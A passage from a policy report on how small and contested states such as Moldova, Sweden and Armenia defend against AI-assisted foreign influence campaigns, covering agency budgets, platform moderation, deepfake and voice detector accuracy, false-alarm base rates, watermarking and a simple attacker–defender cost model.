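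The day after the vote, the agency and the national cyber security centre announced that they had seen no major attack or influence attempt (B.T.'s *Svenske myndigheder* (2026)). Karin Lönnheden, the agency's head of operations, said the finding covered only "extensive" coordinated activity by actors the agency follows (Digi.no's *Ingen store angrep mot valget i Sverige* (2026)). Preliminary results had the two political blocs almost level, so a small undetected campaign could in principle have changed the outcome.

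Three weeks later, Sweden Herald's *Swedish election fraud claims spread abroad, driven by anti-immigration accounts* (2026) reported that discussion of Sweden abroad had mostly been about alleged election fraud, and that large accounts critical of immigration had driven it. The agency's remit covers foreign actors who intend to harm Sweden or manipulate its people, so a foreign commentator who believes a false story may fall outside it.

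The agency should not be credited with the quiet election, because it had said before the vote that Sweden and its elections were not currently a priority, presumably for the foreign actors it watches. The agency had also grown during a lull. According to its annual report, analysts had more time for in-depth work in 2025 partly because nobody ran a campaign on the scale of 2022 and 2023, when one campaign spread false claims that Swedish social services were abducting Muslim children. Nobody knows how well its 86 people would cope with the pressure Moldova faced.

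### What the platforms decide

Removing fake accounts is mostly up to the platforms, but the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest ones to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. In the first reports, from autumn 2023, TikTok listed 869 moderators for German, 167 for Romanian, 9 for Latvian and 6 for Estonian. X listed 81 for German, 1 for Latvian and none for Romanian or Estonian. The platforms have reorganised since, so current numbers may differ, but the reports show the pattern of far fewer moderators for these smaller languages than for German.

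TikTok had about one moderator per 100,000 people in Germany and one per 200,000 in Latvia, a modest gap relative to population. But after days off, Latvia's nine moderators keep fewer than two people on duty at any hour, and X's only Latvian moderator would have been off duty for three-quarters of the week. A coordinated burst of posts on the night before an election could easily overwhelm a team of that size. Staff who read the language matter less for finding fake accounts that can be detected by their behaviour, such as posting in unison.

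Moldova benefits from sharing a language with Romania, a far larger EU country, and from the many moderators who read Russian. Armenia and Georgia have no such advantage. Armenian and Georgian are not official EU languages, so the platforms do not have to report how many moderators read them.

The EU also has more power to make platforms open their data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Moldova, Armenia and Taiwan are outside the EU and can't impose such fines under its law, but they benefit when European researchers investigate a network that also targets them.

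Accounts differ on how platforms responded to Moldova's requests. The Centre told parliament that in the second half of 2025 it had reported 976 posts, accounts and advertisements to platforms in 113 requests, and that the platforms blocked 77% of them. International election observers found that platforms did not act on most of the state's requests during the campaign. The two findings probably cover different periods and agencies, and the Centre was reporting on its own performance.

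Even the Centre's own figure, 976 items in six months, comes to only about five a day. The monitoring hub FACT counted an average of 430 AI-made TikTok videos a day in the weeks before the vote. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because one report can cover an account with hundreds of videos. But the Centre clearly can't examine such videos one by one, and its reports are best used against whole networks.

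### Borrowed defence

Small states make up part of the shortfall with help from abroad, which for Moldova and Armenia comes mainly from the EU. EEAS (2026), the service's June report on its own work, describes two years of training for Moldovan officials, journalists and civil society groups, and a tool for analysing media and foreign manipulation. Poland, Romania and the Netherlands joined the EEAS in monitoring Moldova's 2025 election. The EEAS then used what it had learned to set up monitoring for Armenia's 2026 election.

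The EU also sent people to Moldova. Its civilian mission there, the EU Partnership Mission, designed a course for local trainers so that the skills would stay in the country. In 2025 the EU deployed its first rapid response team for hybrid threats, which are campaigns that combine propaganda with methods such as cyberattacks and illicit payments. The team spent a month in Moldova before the vote, and Sweden supplied one of its experts.

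Sweden's agency had its handbooks and a card game about influence campaigns translated into Romanian for the Moldovan Centre. Germany's development agency, GIZ, helped Moldova set up a unit to counter propaganda because the authorities lacked the ability to identify, analyse and tackle manipulated information.

Such help is cheap for the giver. Sweden's aid agency paid 2.26 million kronor, or about €100,000 each, for two analysts to work at the EEAS in Brussels. One analyst at that rate would cost a sixth of the Moldovan Centre's approved budget. The Swedish agency also argues that helping Moldova, Romania and Ukraine prepares it for actors who could target Sweden.

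The G7 Rapid Response Mechanism lends small states its members' analysts. Several members and associates worked on the Moldovan election for about a year, in consultation with the country's government. The mechanism's strength is attribution, since its partners could say with high confidence that what they found was linked to Russian operations they already knew about. Its public report came out too late to warn voters, although officials could share findings privately before the vote.

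The European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE) in Helsinki offers its member states research, training and exercises. It has no power to remove accounts or arrest anyone.

Sanctions hinder attackers, sometimes only briefly. In 2023 the EU created a sanctions list for people who destabilise Moldova and put Shor on it. A year later, according to the police, his network could still buy votes through a Russian bank that was also under sanctions. Sanctions can still stop a named person from using European banks or hiring European contractors, and they affect a firm with clients in Europe more than a network that relies on cash and cryptocurrency.

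Foreign help with defence also carries a political risk. Russian operations spread the claim that Moldova's government was a pawn of the EU and NATO. Each visit by a team of European experts, however useful, gives people who spread that claim a real example to cite. Training Moldovans to train others carries less of this risk than having foreigners speak for the state.

### When a helper leaves

Until recently the United States was one of the main sources of such help. In June 2024 it joined Britain and Canada in publicly accusing Russia of plotting to interfere in Moldova's presidential election, an accusation few small states could make as credibly on their own.

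The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which exposed foreign propaganda, had about 120 staff and an annual budget of $61 million, nearly 90 times the budget approved for Moldova's Centre. Its legal mandate lapsed in December 2024, and in April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the smaller office that had replaced it. The administration also disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence. Magnus Hjort, director general of the Swedish agency, writes in the foreword to its annual report that the security environment has become unpredictable partly because of the American closures, American criticism of the EU's work on disinformation and a planned withdrawal from Hybrid CoE.

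The American government has not replaced this work at home either. Before the 2026 midterm elections, officials described weakening cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*).

Aid to media and civil society fell at the same time. In February 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting office said it had cancelled $22 million for political participation in Moldova. This was roughly 30 times the Centre's approved annual budget, although the grant would have gone to other organisations and probably covered several years. The administration also tried to cut off funding for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, which broadcasts in Romanian, Armenian and Georgian. The EU offered €5.5 million in emergency funding, roughly 4% of the broadcaster's earlier annual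 budget of about $142 million.

These cuts did not visibly decide Moldova's 2025 election, since European states stepped in and the governing party kept its majority. The lost support was relatively easy to replace because Moldova is an EU candidate that borders Romania, and Europeans had a strong interest in the result. Pacific and African countries have no equivalent neighbour, although EEAS staff now monitor information manipulation in 16 countries and regions of Africa. The cuts may also do slower damage, because a newsroom that closes in 2025 will be missing at the next election and nobody can rebuild its audience in a month.

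### Do resilience rankings predict anything?

Governments and donors often use international rankings to judge how well prepared a country is. The most relevant is the Media Literacy Index from the Open Society Institute in Sofia, which covers about 40 European countries. It combines press freedom, school test results, university attendance, trust in other people and online participation in public affairs. These plausibly help people resist propaganda, but despite its name, the index includes no test of whether people can recognise a false story. Finland regularly comes first.

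Rankings of cyber capacity don't directly measure how well a state can defend itself against generative AI. The International Telecommunication Union's Global Cybersecurity Index scores laws, technical measures, organisations, training and cooperation, and a country could do well on all five without employing anyone to look for fake accounts. The Government AI Readiness Index, by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, assesses how well a government could use AI in public services. A high score may show that a state could adopt AI tools for defence, but it doesn't show that those tools work in the national language.

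The publishers of these three rankings do not test them against the reach or effects of real influence operations. The cases here can't test them either. Romania and Moldova both sit in the lower part of the media literacy table, but Romania's court annulled an election while Moldova's government survived a heavier campaign. Sweden ranks near the top and had a quiet election, but it was probably not a priority target. A raw comparison would therefore confuse resilience with not being targeted.

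National measures have similar problems. The Moldovan Centre counts among its main achievements its own National Information Resilience Index, which it used to gauge the country's "social climate". An agency that designs the measure by which others may judge it has an interest in the result. In Sweden, 58% of people in a 2025 survey saw information influence as a concrete threat, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Information influence perceived as the greatest threat*. Before the 2026 election, 64% of adults thought foreign attempts to influence the country were likely. These answers show awareness, but alarmed people may check what they read more carefully or stop trusting accurate news as well.

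The Swedish agency grades its work "good" if it meets its targets or at least matches the previous year. The targets mostly concern output, such as reaching about 18,000 people through training, lectures and its website. An outcome test would follow one foreign network that attacks several countries at once, measure what share of each population it reaches, and check whether that share is smaller in countries with better scores or larger agencies. Networks such as Operation Overload and the Pravda sites would suit a first attempt because they already publish in many languages.

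## Can AI help the defender as much as the attacker?

Small states cannot hire enough people to check every fake. Before Moldova's 2025 election, monitors counted about 430 new AI-made videos a day, while the country's agency reports about five items a day. But if AI lets one operator run hundreds of accounts, it might also let one analyst keep track of them. The evidence for this varies widely between defensive tasks.

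### Spotting fake images and video

A deepfake detector is a model trained on labelled examples of real and fake media. It scores each new file, and the user treats the file as fake if the score passes a chosen threshold. Developers often report 98% or 99% accuracy, usually on standard test collections.

Detectors are less accurate on social media than those figures suggest. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, tested eight detectors on clips from five platforms, including TikTok and YouTube. One detector scored 99% on a standard test but 69% on these clips. Most of the standard collections contain fakes made with methods more than three years old. Platforms also compress uploads, and users add subtitles and filters, which makes fakes harder to recognise. The team retrained detectors on newer and messier examples, and they did about 10%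 better on unfamiliar material.

Political fakes are even harder to detect. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from social media, mostly American, that fact-checkers or news media had already established as real or fake. It measured how often a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random genuine item, so 50% is no better than guessing. The best academic detectors scored about 75% on images and 74% on video. Four commercial tools scored above 94% on images, but the best of the three that accepted video reached only 78%. Because most of the videos were fake, labelling every video fake would have been right more often than any of the three tools at their normal settings.

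Three older detectors from a US defence research programme that has ended did worst, perhaps because nobody maintains them. A detector is therefore a recurring expense, though not necessarily a large one. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) tuned a simple open method until it reached 81% on fakes that circulated in 2024, against 82% for the best commercial product. A small state would still need someone who can do the tuning.

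Many detectors also look mainly for faces. When a manipulated video of the bombing of Tehran's Evin prison spread in June 2025, forensic teams found that many of the most advanced tools relied on people being in the picture, according to Tech Policy Press. A fake of a burning power station could cause panic without showing any people.

### Do detectors work in small languages?

Unlike images, voices and text need translation. In *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) ran 11 public voice detectors on artificial speech in 66 languages. The table shows the share of fakes the detectors caught in English and four languages of small states.

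| Language | Worst detector | Median detector | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 13% | 93% |
| Latvian | 0.2% | 12% | 92% |
| Lithuanian | 0.2% | 8% | 99% |
| Georgian | 20% | 56% | 92% |
| Armenian | 33% | 47% | 99.8% |

The test's comparison of Georgian and Armenian with English is unreliable, although it suggests that the first two are better protected. The fakes came from a different mix of speech programs in each language, and the test included no real speech, so a detector that called every Armenian recording fake would have scored 100%. The detector that caught 99.8% of the Armenian fakes had a 41% error rate on the recordings used to set its threshold. The test does show that a detector's results in one language are a poor guide to its results in another. One detector's catch rate differed by 94 percentage points between English and Polish fakes from the same speech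 program.

The best detectors do much better in languages with little training data. In a 2026 competition, the top five entries averaged 82% in those languages and 87% in the languages with the most data, on a score that counts both missed fakes and false alarms (*AT-ADD* (2026)). The winner's scores for the two groups differed by less than two points.

Detectors of AI-generated text work much better when trained on local languages. In *CEAID*, Macko and Kopal (2025) call existing tools almost unusable outside English. They trained detectors on five Central European languages, and these scored about 97% overall on the measure Lin and colleagues used. The detectors did as well in Slovak, which was not one of the five, so neighbouring states could share a detector. Armenian and Georgian, however, have no large, closely related language to draw on. The results are also somewhat dated, because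 the test texts came from models such as GPT-3.5, and other researchers have found GPT-4's writing harder to detect.

### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector can flag more posts than a small team can check. In an invented example, analysts scan 100,000 posts, of which 1% are fake, with a detector that correctly classifies 95% of both real and fake posts. It flags 950 of the 1,000 fakes, but also 4,950 of the 99,000 genuine posts. Only 16% of the flagged posts are fake, and checking all 5,900 at two minutes each would take one person about five weeks.

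If *f* is the share of posts that are fake and *a* is the detector's accuracy, then

share of alarms that are right = *f* × *a* / (*f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *a*))

The table applies the formula to other invented cases, each with 100,000 posts.

| Share of posts that are fake | Detector's accuracy | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 690 | 30,690 | 2% |
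| 1% | 95% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1% | 99% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 20% | 95% | 19,000 | 4,000 | 83% |

Raising a detector's accuracy from 95% to 99% helps less than running it on posts that are already suspect. An agency should therefore first find accounts that look suspicious for some other reason, then run the detector on their posts rather than on the whole national conversation.

AI use is also a poor indicator that a post is deceptive. A pensioner might use a chatbot to tidy up a genuine complaint about heating bills, while a paid troll may type every word by hand.

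### Watching accounts rather than posts

Investigators can find suspicious accounts by their behaviour. Olejnik recommends looking for bursts of near-simultaneous replies, posting hours that line up too neatly, and phrases that reappear weeks apart with small changes. An operator can swap one language model for another in an afternoon, but servers and scheduling software are harder to replace, so they are better evidence of who is behind a campaign.

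Timing and shared servers look the same in every language, which makes them especially useful clues for a small state. They also avoid the problem of false alarms, because investigators can carefully examine a cluster of 200 linked accounts once instead of judging thousands of posts.

But the platforms hold the most useful data, such as internet addresses. A Moldovan or Armenian agency sees only what is public unless a platform chooses to help. Olejnik wants platforms to keep records of whole conversations so that outsiders can audit them within privacy law. Olejnik gives no detection rates, so nobody can compare the accuracy of this approach with that of the detectors.

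Coordinated posting does not prove deceit, because trade unions, fan clubs and party youth wings also post in unison. Removing such accounts by mistake silences a whole group of citizens at once. Defenders still need evidence that the accounts hide who runs them.

### More work from a small team

Language models could translate posts, group near-identical ones and rank claims by how fast they spread, so that analysts see the fastest first. If each video takes five minutes to check, 430 videos take about 36 hours, which is more than four people can do in a working day. If a model sorted the videos into 40 storylines and an analyst watched one example of each, the job would take a little over three hours. The five minutes and the 40 storylines are invented figures, and the calculation assumes that the model sorts correctly.

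Published arguments for such tools rely largely on this kind of reasoning. Hanhijärvi sensibly urges democracies to combine new technology with conventional countermeasures, but doesn't show how much time the technology saves. A proper trial would have to measure that time and also count the campaigns a team missed because the model ranked them too low.

There is better evidence that models should not make the final decision. Between February and August 2026 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, questioned the main chatbots about American election conspiracy theories. Half the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, according to Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, in Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The chatbots were also bad at recognising AI-generated images, including their own. Full Fact, a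 British fact-checking charity, found 39 major errors in the first five months of a similar trial, and most of the models it asked mistook an AI image of an aircraft window for a real one.

Errors will probably be more common in languages that models handle badly. Attackers have the same problem, but a clumsy post does them little harm, while an agency that accuses somebody because of a mistranslation may lose the public's trust for years.

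### Can a chatbot talk people out of a false belief?

Conversation made chatbots persuasive in the political experiments, and it also works for correcting false beliefs. In the best-known study, published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo over three rounds, in which the model responded to the specific evidence they gave, while others chatted about an unrelated subject. The discussions reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later, whereas political persuasion usually loses more than half its effect within a month.

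Commercial chatbots often dispute conspiracy theories without any special instruction. In the Brennan Center's study, every chatbot disputed every conspiracy theory, even when the researchers posed as believers and kept pushing. Norden notes that the chatbots often praised the user's patriotism before presenting the facts, which can make a correction easier to accept. The study measured only the chatbots' answers, so it cannot show whether they would have changed anyone's mind.

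These were also familiar American stories that journalists had debunked many times. A chatbot has far less to draw on when a rumour is new or local. Fact-checkers still have a role in these cases, because some chatbots in Full Fact's trial corrected themselves days later, often citing the charity's articles. A fact-check in Romanian or Armenian can therefore reach people through a chatbot even if they never visit the site that published it.

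Prebunking means warning people about a manipulation technique before they meet it. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short videos as YouTube advertisements that explained two tricks, emotionally manipulative language and false choices. Viewers recognised the tricks about 5% more often when YouTube asked them within a day. The gain was small, but advertisements reach people who would never argue with a chatbot. AI could make such videos cheaper, though cheap translation may not be enough. When Google's Jigsaw unit ran prebunking videos about Ukrainian refugees in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, they had little effect in Slovakia. The company said one possible reason was that the Slovak versions were dubbed and not made for local viewers.

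Language models can also write prebunking text. Mitchell Linegar and colleagues tested AI-written warnings on more than 4,000 American voters in 2024. The warnings reduced belief in common election myths, and the effect was still there a week later. A week is long enough to help against a predictable rumour about postal votes, but an agency cannot warn people about the details of a scandal that an operator has not yet invented.

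### Marking what is genuine, and what AI made

Labels offer another way to avoid guessing. Google's SynthID puts an invisible watermark in images made with Google's AI tools. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark helped expose a fake picture of the American senator Mitch McConnell in July 2026, and that it survived repeated screenshots and reposts. OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026 and also attaches a signed record of where a file came from and how it has been edited, using the industry-standard C2PA format.

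A watermark can show that a particular company's tool made an image, but a missing watermark shows very little because many open-weight models don't add one. California has required digital labels in AI-generated images since August 2026, but most chatbots don't look for them (Ahmed, 2026, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*). The law doesn't require one company's label to be readable by another company's tool, so a fact-checker may have to try several tools.

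The checking tools have made mistakes too. Google's Gemini chatbot gave The Intercept (2026) contradictory answers about one doctored White House image. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) describes Gemini apparently mixing up results for different files within one chat. Three months later, Google updated its detector after the tool labelled five images from politicians as AI-made or edited, though the people who posted them denied this (Full Fact, 2026). Some of these errors may have come from the chatbot's reporting rather than the watermark itself, but a voter who asks Gemini cannot tell which is at fault.

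Governments can also digitally sign their own messages. An election commission keeps a secret digital key and publishes a matching public one. It uses the secret key to sign each announcement, and anyone with the public key can check that the commission signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. This costs little, works in any language and doesn't require guessing whether AI made something. It would help newsrooms deal with forged notices such as the one falsely claiming that Moldova's 2025 election was about to be cancelled.

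Signatures do nothing against a fake leak. The recording of Slovakia's Michal Šimečka purported to be a private conversation, and nobody signs those.

### When people dismiss real evidence

In spring 2026 NewsGuard ran 15 genuine news photographs of the war between the United States and Iran through five detection tools. The tools called them AI-made in 10 of 75 verdicts, as Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) report in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*. One tool was wrong about six of the 15. Two made no such mistakes, but they were also the worst at catching photographs that the researchers had seriously altered with AI. The five tools agreed on only ten of the full set of 45 real and edited images.

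People use AI detectors' errors to discredit real footage. When Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video from a café to show that he was alive, social media users shared a detector's result that it was 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. Other pictures of the café confirmed that the video was real. Somebody had apparently applied a filter that blurred the background.

Politicians can try to escape blame by dismissing real recordings as deepfakes. A Ghanaian vice-presidential candidate did this with a video that experts at WITNESS, a human rights organisation, later confirmed was authentic. The experts' finding was difficult to explain because, as anlen and Wojciak note in *TRIED*, it is harder to prove that nobody has manipulated a file than to find a trace of manipulation. In another case, loud music hid the traces experts needed to assess a recording said to feature Georgia's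 president. An agency may have to tell voters that it doesn't know whether a recording is real, and each side can then believe what suits it.

The lawyers Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". In experiments on American voters published in 2024, Kaylyn Schiff and colleagues found that politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation won back some support when voters had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. That may change as convincing fake videos become common. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts already worry American voters will start to doubt what is real.

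Public warnings about deepfakes make the claim that a genuine recording is fake a little more believable. An agency can limit this harm by announcing which recordings it has found to be genuine as well as which are fake. It should also publish the evidence behind each finding instead of a percentage from a detector.

### What each side can afford to get wrong

An attacker can succeed even if 990 of its 1,000 fakes fail, but a defender that makes 990 wrong accusations loses its credibility. The defender must also respect privacy and free speech, show its evidence and persuade people who may dislike the government, and better AI does little to make this easier.

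The defender also usually responds late. A forensic team may need a day to examine a recording, and Slovakia's campaign silence lasted two days. AI can shorten the examination, but someone still has to decide whether to trust the result and then get voters to listen.

Larger campaigns are easier to expose. Ten fake accounts form 45 pairs, while 1,000 form 499,500, and any pair that shares a server or a posting schedule can lead investigators to both. Operators also have more chances to make mistakes as a campaign grows. DC Weekly's operators, for example, left a model's notes in their articles. An AI company can also catch operators who use its chatbot. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, finds it encouraging that OpenAI caught the Iranian operation with the invented journalists, though legitimate outlets had already published articles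 from it.

However, a campaign's visibility depends on its absolute size. Engaging 2% of voters means reaching 600,000 people in an electorate of 30 million but 30,000 in one of 1.5 million. A campaign can reach the smaller number with fewer accounts, which leave fewer traces.

AI probably helps the attacker more in the last days before a vote, when a single fake can spread faster than anyone can check it. Over several months the two sides look closer to even, because a long campaign leaves evidence that defenders have time to trace if platforms share their data. For a team of 29 people, signed announcements and help finding linked accounts look like better first purchases than a general deepfake detector.

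## Does being small or contested raise the risk in itself?

Moldova has few taxpayers, so its agency against disinformation has at most 29 staff. Those staff have a lot to monitor because Russia opposes Moldova's move towards the EU. Moldova is both small and contested, whereas Malta is only small and Ukraine is only contested. If smallness alone raises the risk, cheap AI is a worry for about a hundred countries. If the risk comes mainly from having a powerful opponent, it is a worry for far fewer, and some of those are large.

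### Why smallness might help an attacker

Large states supply public goods more cheaply because more taxpayers share the cost. According to Thorhallsson, the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore made this argument about states in general. It applies well to round-the-clock monitoring, which needs as many people in Moldova as in France.

A campaign also has to change fewer votes in a small electorate. To reverse a margin that is a share *m* of the *N* votes cast, it must switch about *m* × *N* / 2 voters. Moldova's 2024 referendum had a margin of 0.7%, so about 5,300 voters switching sides would have reversed the result. With 30 million voters, the same margin would take about 105,000. But electoral rules can also let a small number of votes decide an election in a large country. In the 2016 US presidential election, more than 130 million people voted, but a combined margin of fewer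 than 80,000 votes in three states decided the winner.

An election that is cheap to influence attracts a sponsor only if the result matters to them, and small states can matter more than their size suggests. Each member of the UN General Assembly has one vote, and most EU foreign policy decisions require every government to agree. Most of the dozen or so governments that recognise Taiwan run very small countries, and Taiwan loses an ally each time one switches to Beijing.

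Adamides and Petrikkos (2023), in *Small European states in the hybrid warfare era*, ask whether small member states can serve as a "Trojan horse" for attacks on the whole EU. They cite Chinese hackers who used Cypriot diplomatic credentials to read EU material on foreign affairs, security and migration. That was espionage, but a sponsor who wants to block an EU decision could likewise start with whichever member is easiest to influence.

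Small languages are a further weakness, since platforms employ few moderators who read them. *Politics and Propaganda on Social Media* (2024), a study of how Twitter and Meta handle state-linked operations, suggests that a country's economic power may deter platforms from acting against its operations, because removing users there can be costly. The study's point concerns the countries behind the operations, but a target with a small market also has little to bargain with, as Moldovan officials found.

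The cost of translation used to offset some of this, but AI has nearly removed it. The EEAS describes AI-written texts that follow almost the same template in every language, and says operators use AI to keep material flowing "even without clearly defined targets". A small country may therefore now receive propaganda that nobody designed for it, though it is likely to suit readers there badly.

### Why smallness might help a defender

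Small states find it easier to coordinate. Katzenstein (2003) writes in *Small States and Small States Revisited* that anyone who gives a party in a small state's capital can invite all the important political players. The article looks back on a 1985 book about how seven small, rich European states coped with world markets. During an election, such close contact could let the police, the election commission and the main broadcasters agree on a response in an afternoon.

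Katzenstein found that size mattered less than a shared sense of vulnerability, which led governments, employers and unions to cooperate. Bitter domestic conflict had divided the same countries between the wars, when they were just as small. So smallness makes cooperation easier, but people need a reason to cooperate. Estonia had one after riots and cyberattacks in 2007, and it reorganised its cybersecurity. A small state that has never had such a scare may cooperate less than its size would allow.

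People in small societies may also be better at noticing outsiders. A language model can invent a biography for a fake journalist, but in a country of 400,000, readers can ask around and find no former colleagues or classmates. Nobody seems to have tested this argument. Sponsors can also avoid this scrutiny by hiring real locals, as Ilan Shor's network did in Moldova, and people on TikTok rarely know who runs the accounts they watch.

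Trust may also be higher in small states. Alesina and Spolaore expect their citizens to disagree less about what government should do, so a foreign campaign would have fewer divisions to exploit. Moldova is an exception, with its Russian-speaking minority, an autonomous Gagauz region and a breakaway territory. Thorhallsson also cites research on Pacific microstates where politicians influence the local media and elections may be decided by cronyism instead of policy. In such places, knowing everyone may make voters more suspicious of official warnings.

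### Too small to be worth attacking

The remaining argument in favour of smallness is that small targets attract few attackers because there is little to gain. In computer security, many badly protected companies have relied on this. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls them "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, understaff their security teams and install fixes late. In Britain, for example, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

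Most of these companies escaped serious harm because an attack cost more than it was likely to earn. Cheaper attacks put them at risk even if their defences are no worse, just as cheaper campaigns make smaller elections worth targeting.

Murphy and Stone argue that AI lowers the attacker's costs because it can run much of an attack without supervision, coach people who lack technical skill and disguise who is responsible, which reduces the risk of arrest. They add that the usual comparison of attack with defence is misleading for trailing-edge companies, because it assumes that the defender will respond to a growing threat. These companies mostly increase their spending after they have been attacked. Years before hackers stole the records of about 148 million people in 2017, the American credit agency Equifax had identified serious flaws in how it installed security fixes.

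Some small states resemble these companies. A government that has never faced a foreign campaign will struggle to justify setting up an agency to counter one. When Adamides and Petrikkos asked Maltese experts about threats in 2021 and 2022, the experts mentioned rising sea levels, unrest in Libya and the water supply. Attackers can also reuse their methods, much as hackers use one software flaw against many companies. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, writes in the EEAS report that the methods used against Moldova in 2025 reappeared in Armenia.

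The analogy with ransomware fails in other respects too. A ransom is useful to any criminal, whichever company pays it, but few sponsors have a use for influence over a Maltese election, and cheaper tools don't change that. Hackers were limited mainly by a lack of skilled labour, whereas an influence campaign needs an audience and often local organisers, which AI has made only slightly cheaper. A successful break-in causes damage at once, but people may not read any of a campaign's posts. The EEAS judged that AI-made material had limited impact in 2025 because few real people engaged with it.

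Contested states never had this kind of protection. Russia was targeting Moldova, and China was targeting Taiwan, long before either had language models, because success there was worth a great deal to them. The comparison with trailing-edge companies therefore fits small states that no great power has cared much about. AI will probably bring these states more campaigns, mostly cheap ones consisting of little but text and video.

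### A model with a fixed cost

A simple model shows how these arguments interact. Suppose the attacker invests *A* and the defender invests *D*, of which an amount *F* goes on fixed costs such as round-the-clock monitoring. Only the remainder, *D* − *F*, works against the campaign:

success = *A* / (*A* + *D* − *F*)

Success is the share of its aims that the attacker achieves, from 0 to 1. If fixed costs use up the whole defence budget, success is 1.

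In this invented example, attacker and defender each invest 10 in the small country and 100 in the large one. The fixed cost is 8 in both.

| Situation | Small country | Large country |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| AI doubles *A* | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| AI doubles *A* and halves *F* | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| AI doubles *A* and allies pay all of *F* | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Before AI, the small country has 2 units of working defence against 10 units of attack, while the large one has 92 against 100. When AI doubles the attack, both become more exposed, but the large country's exposure rises by more because the attacker in the small country was already achieving most of its aims.

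Halving the fixed cost triples the small country's working defence, from 2 units to 6. The attack only doubles, so the attacker does worse than before AI. The large country hardly benefits, since its working defence rises only from 92 to 96. The small country breaks even if its fixed cost falls by a quarter, to 6. If AI instead pushes the fixed cost up to 9, perhaps because the agency must also check audio and video, the attacker's success rises to 0.95.

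A small country could end up more or less exposed than before, depending on how AI affects its fixed costs. Nobody has measured that effect, but staff must still be on call at night whatever software they use.

The last row shows that, in this model, the smaller country is more exposed only because of the fixed cost. If allies pay it, the two countries are equally exposed. That agrees with the theory of shelter, which holds that small states make up for their weaknesses by relying on larger states and international organisations. In *The Theory of Shelter*, Thorhallsson and Steinsson (2018) argue that small states want this help to make crises less likely, to get through them and to recover afterwards. The EU's monitoring and its response team in Moldova served the first two of these purposes.

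Thorhallsson and Steinsson warn that a provider of shelter may impose conditions or intrude on the small state's politics, and that membership of international bodies can stretch a small administration. When a team of 29 sends an analyst to a meeting in Brussels, it has one fewer at home. Small members can still help to design their own shelter. *Small State Influence in EU Security Governance* (Vériter, 2024) finds that small states, and Latvia in particular, had a surprising influence on the EU's early policies against disinformation. Armenia and Moldova lack this influence because they are outside the EU.

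### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that attackers spend the same amount per head in both countries. If a determined sponsor invests 30 instead of 10 in the small country, its success before AI is 0.94. An indifferent sponsor that invests 2 has a success of 0.5, slightly less than in the large country. The sponsor's motive can therefore matter as much as a tenfold difference in size.

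The model also leaves out the target's own politicians. International IDEA's *Resisting Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2025) compares Georgia, South Africa, South Korea and the United States, and concludes that foreign campaigns could not succeed without domestic enablers. In Georgia, the ruling elite is pro-Russian and has repressed its pro-democracy opponents. In the United States, domestic actors spread disinformation on a large scale during the 2024 election. Countries of any size can have such enablers, but the model suggests that a small one is less able to withstand them. If a governing party moved 2 of the small country's 10 units to the attacker's side, the remaining 8 would only cover the fixed cost.

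Several other omissions affect the numbers:

- *D* leaves out defences that nobody buys for a particular campaign, such as South Africa's independent electoral institutions. International IDEA thinks that foreign campaigns had rather limited effects there in 2024.
- A doubled output rarely reaches twice as many people, so the jump to 0.91 is probably too large.
- Governments can raise *D* after an attack, though usually too late for the election in question.
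- The formula has no OD-scaling, the pattern in which rising investment helps the attacker first. Here, equal increases on both sides always help the defender.

### What a dispute adds

Adamides and Petrikkos separate size from contested status by comparing Malta with two small states that face what they call an overarching existential threat: Cyprus, from Turkey, and Estonia, from Russia. They argue that governments facing such a threat tend to judge every threat by its connection with their main adversary. These governments may underestimate a campaign that comes from elsewhere or is on a subject that seems unrelated. A dispute can therefore distort a small state's defence as well as attract attacks.

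Three features of a dispute make influence campaigns more likely or more effective. The first is a determined neighbour, which will keep paying for campaigns even when they achieve little, as Russia has in Moldova. Lower costs let such a neighbour produce more material for the same money, but it would have run the campaigns anyway.

Another factor is a minority with ties to that neighbour. Russian is the main language of around a third of Latvia's residents and more than a quarter of Estonia's. Many of them can follow Russian media without a translator, so AI makes a larger difference for the Latvian- and Estonian-speaking majorities, whom the cost of translation used to protect.

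The third feature is disputed territory, where the neighbour can repeatedly cause incidents, such as a closed crossing point or a military exercise, and then exploit them. Cyprus, for example, faces almost daily pressure from Turkey over its maritime zone.

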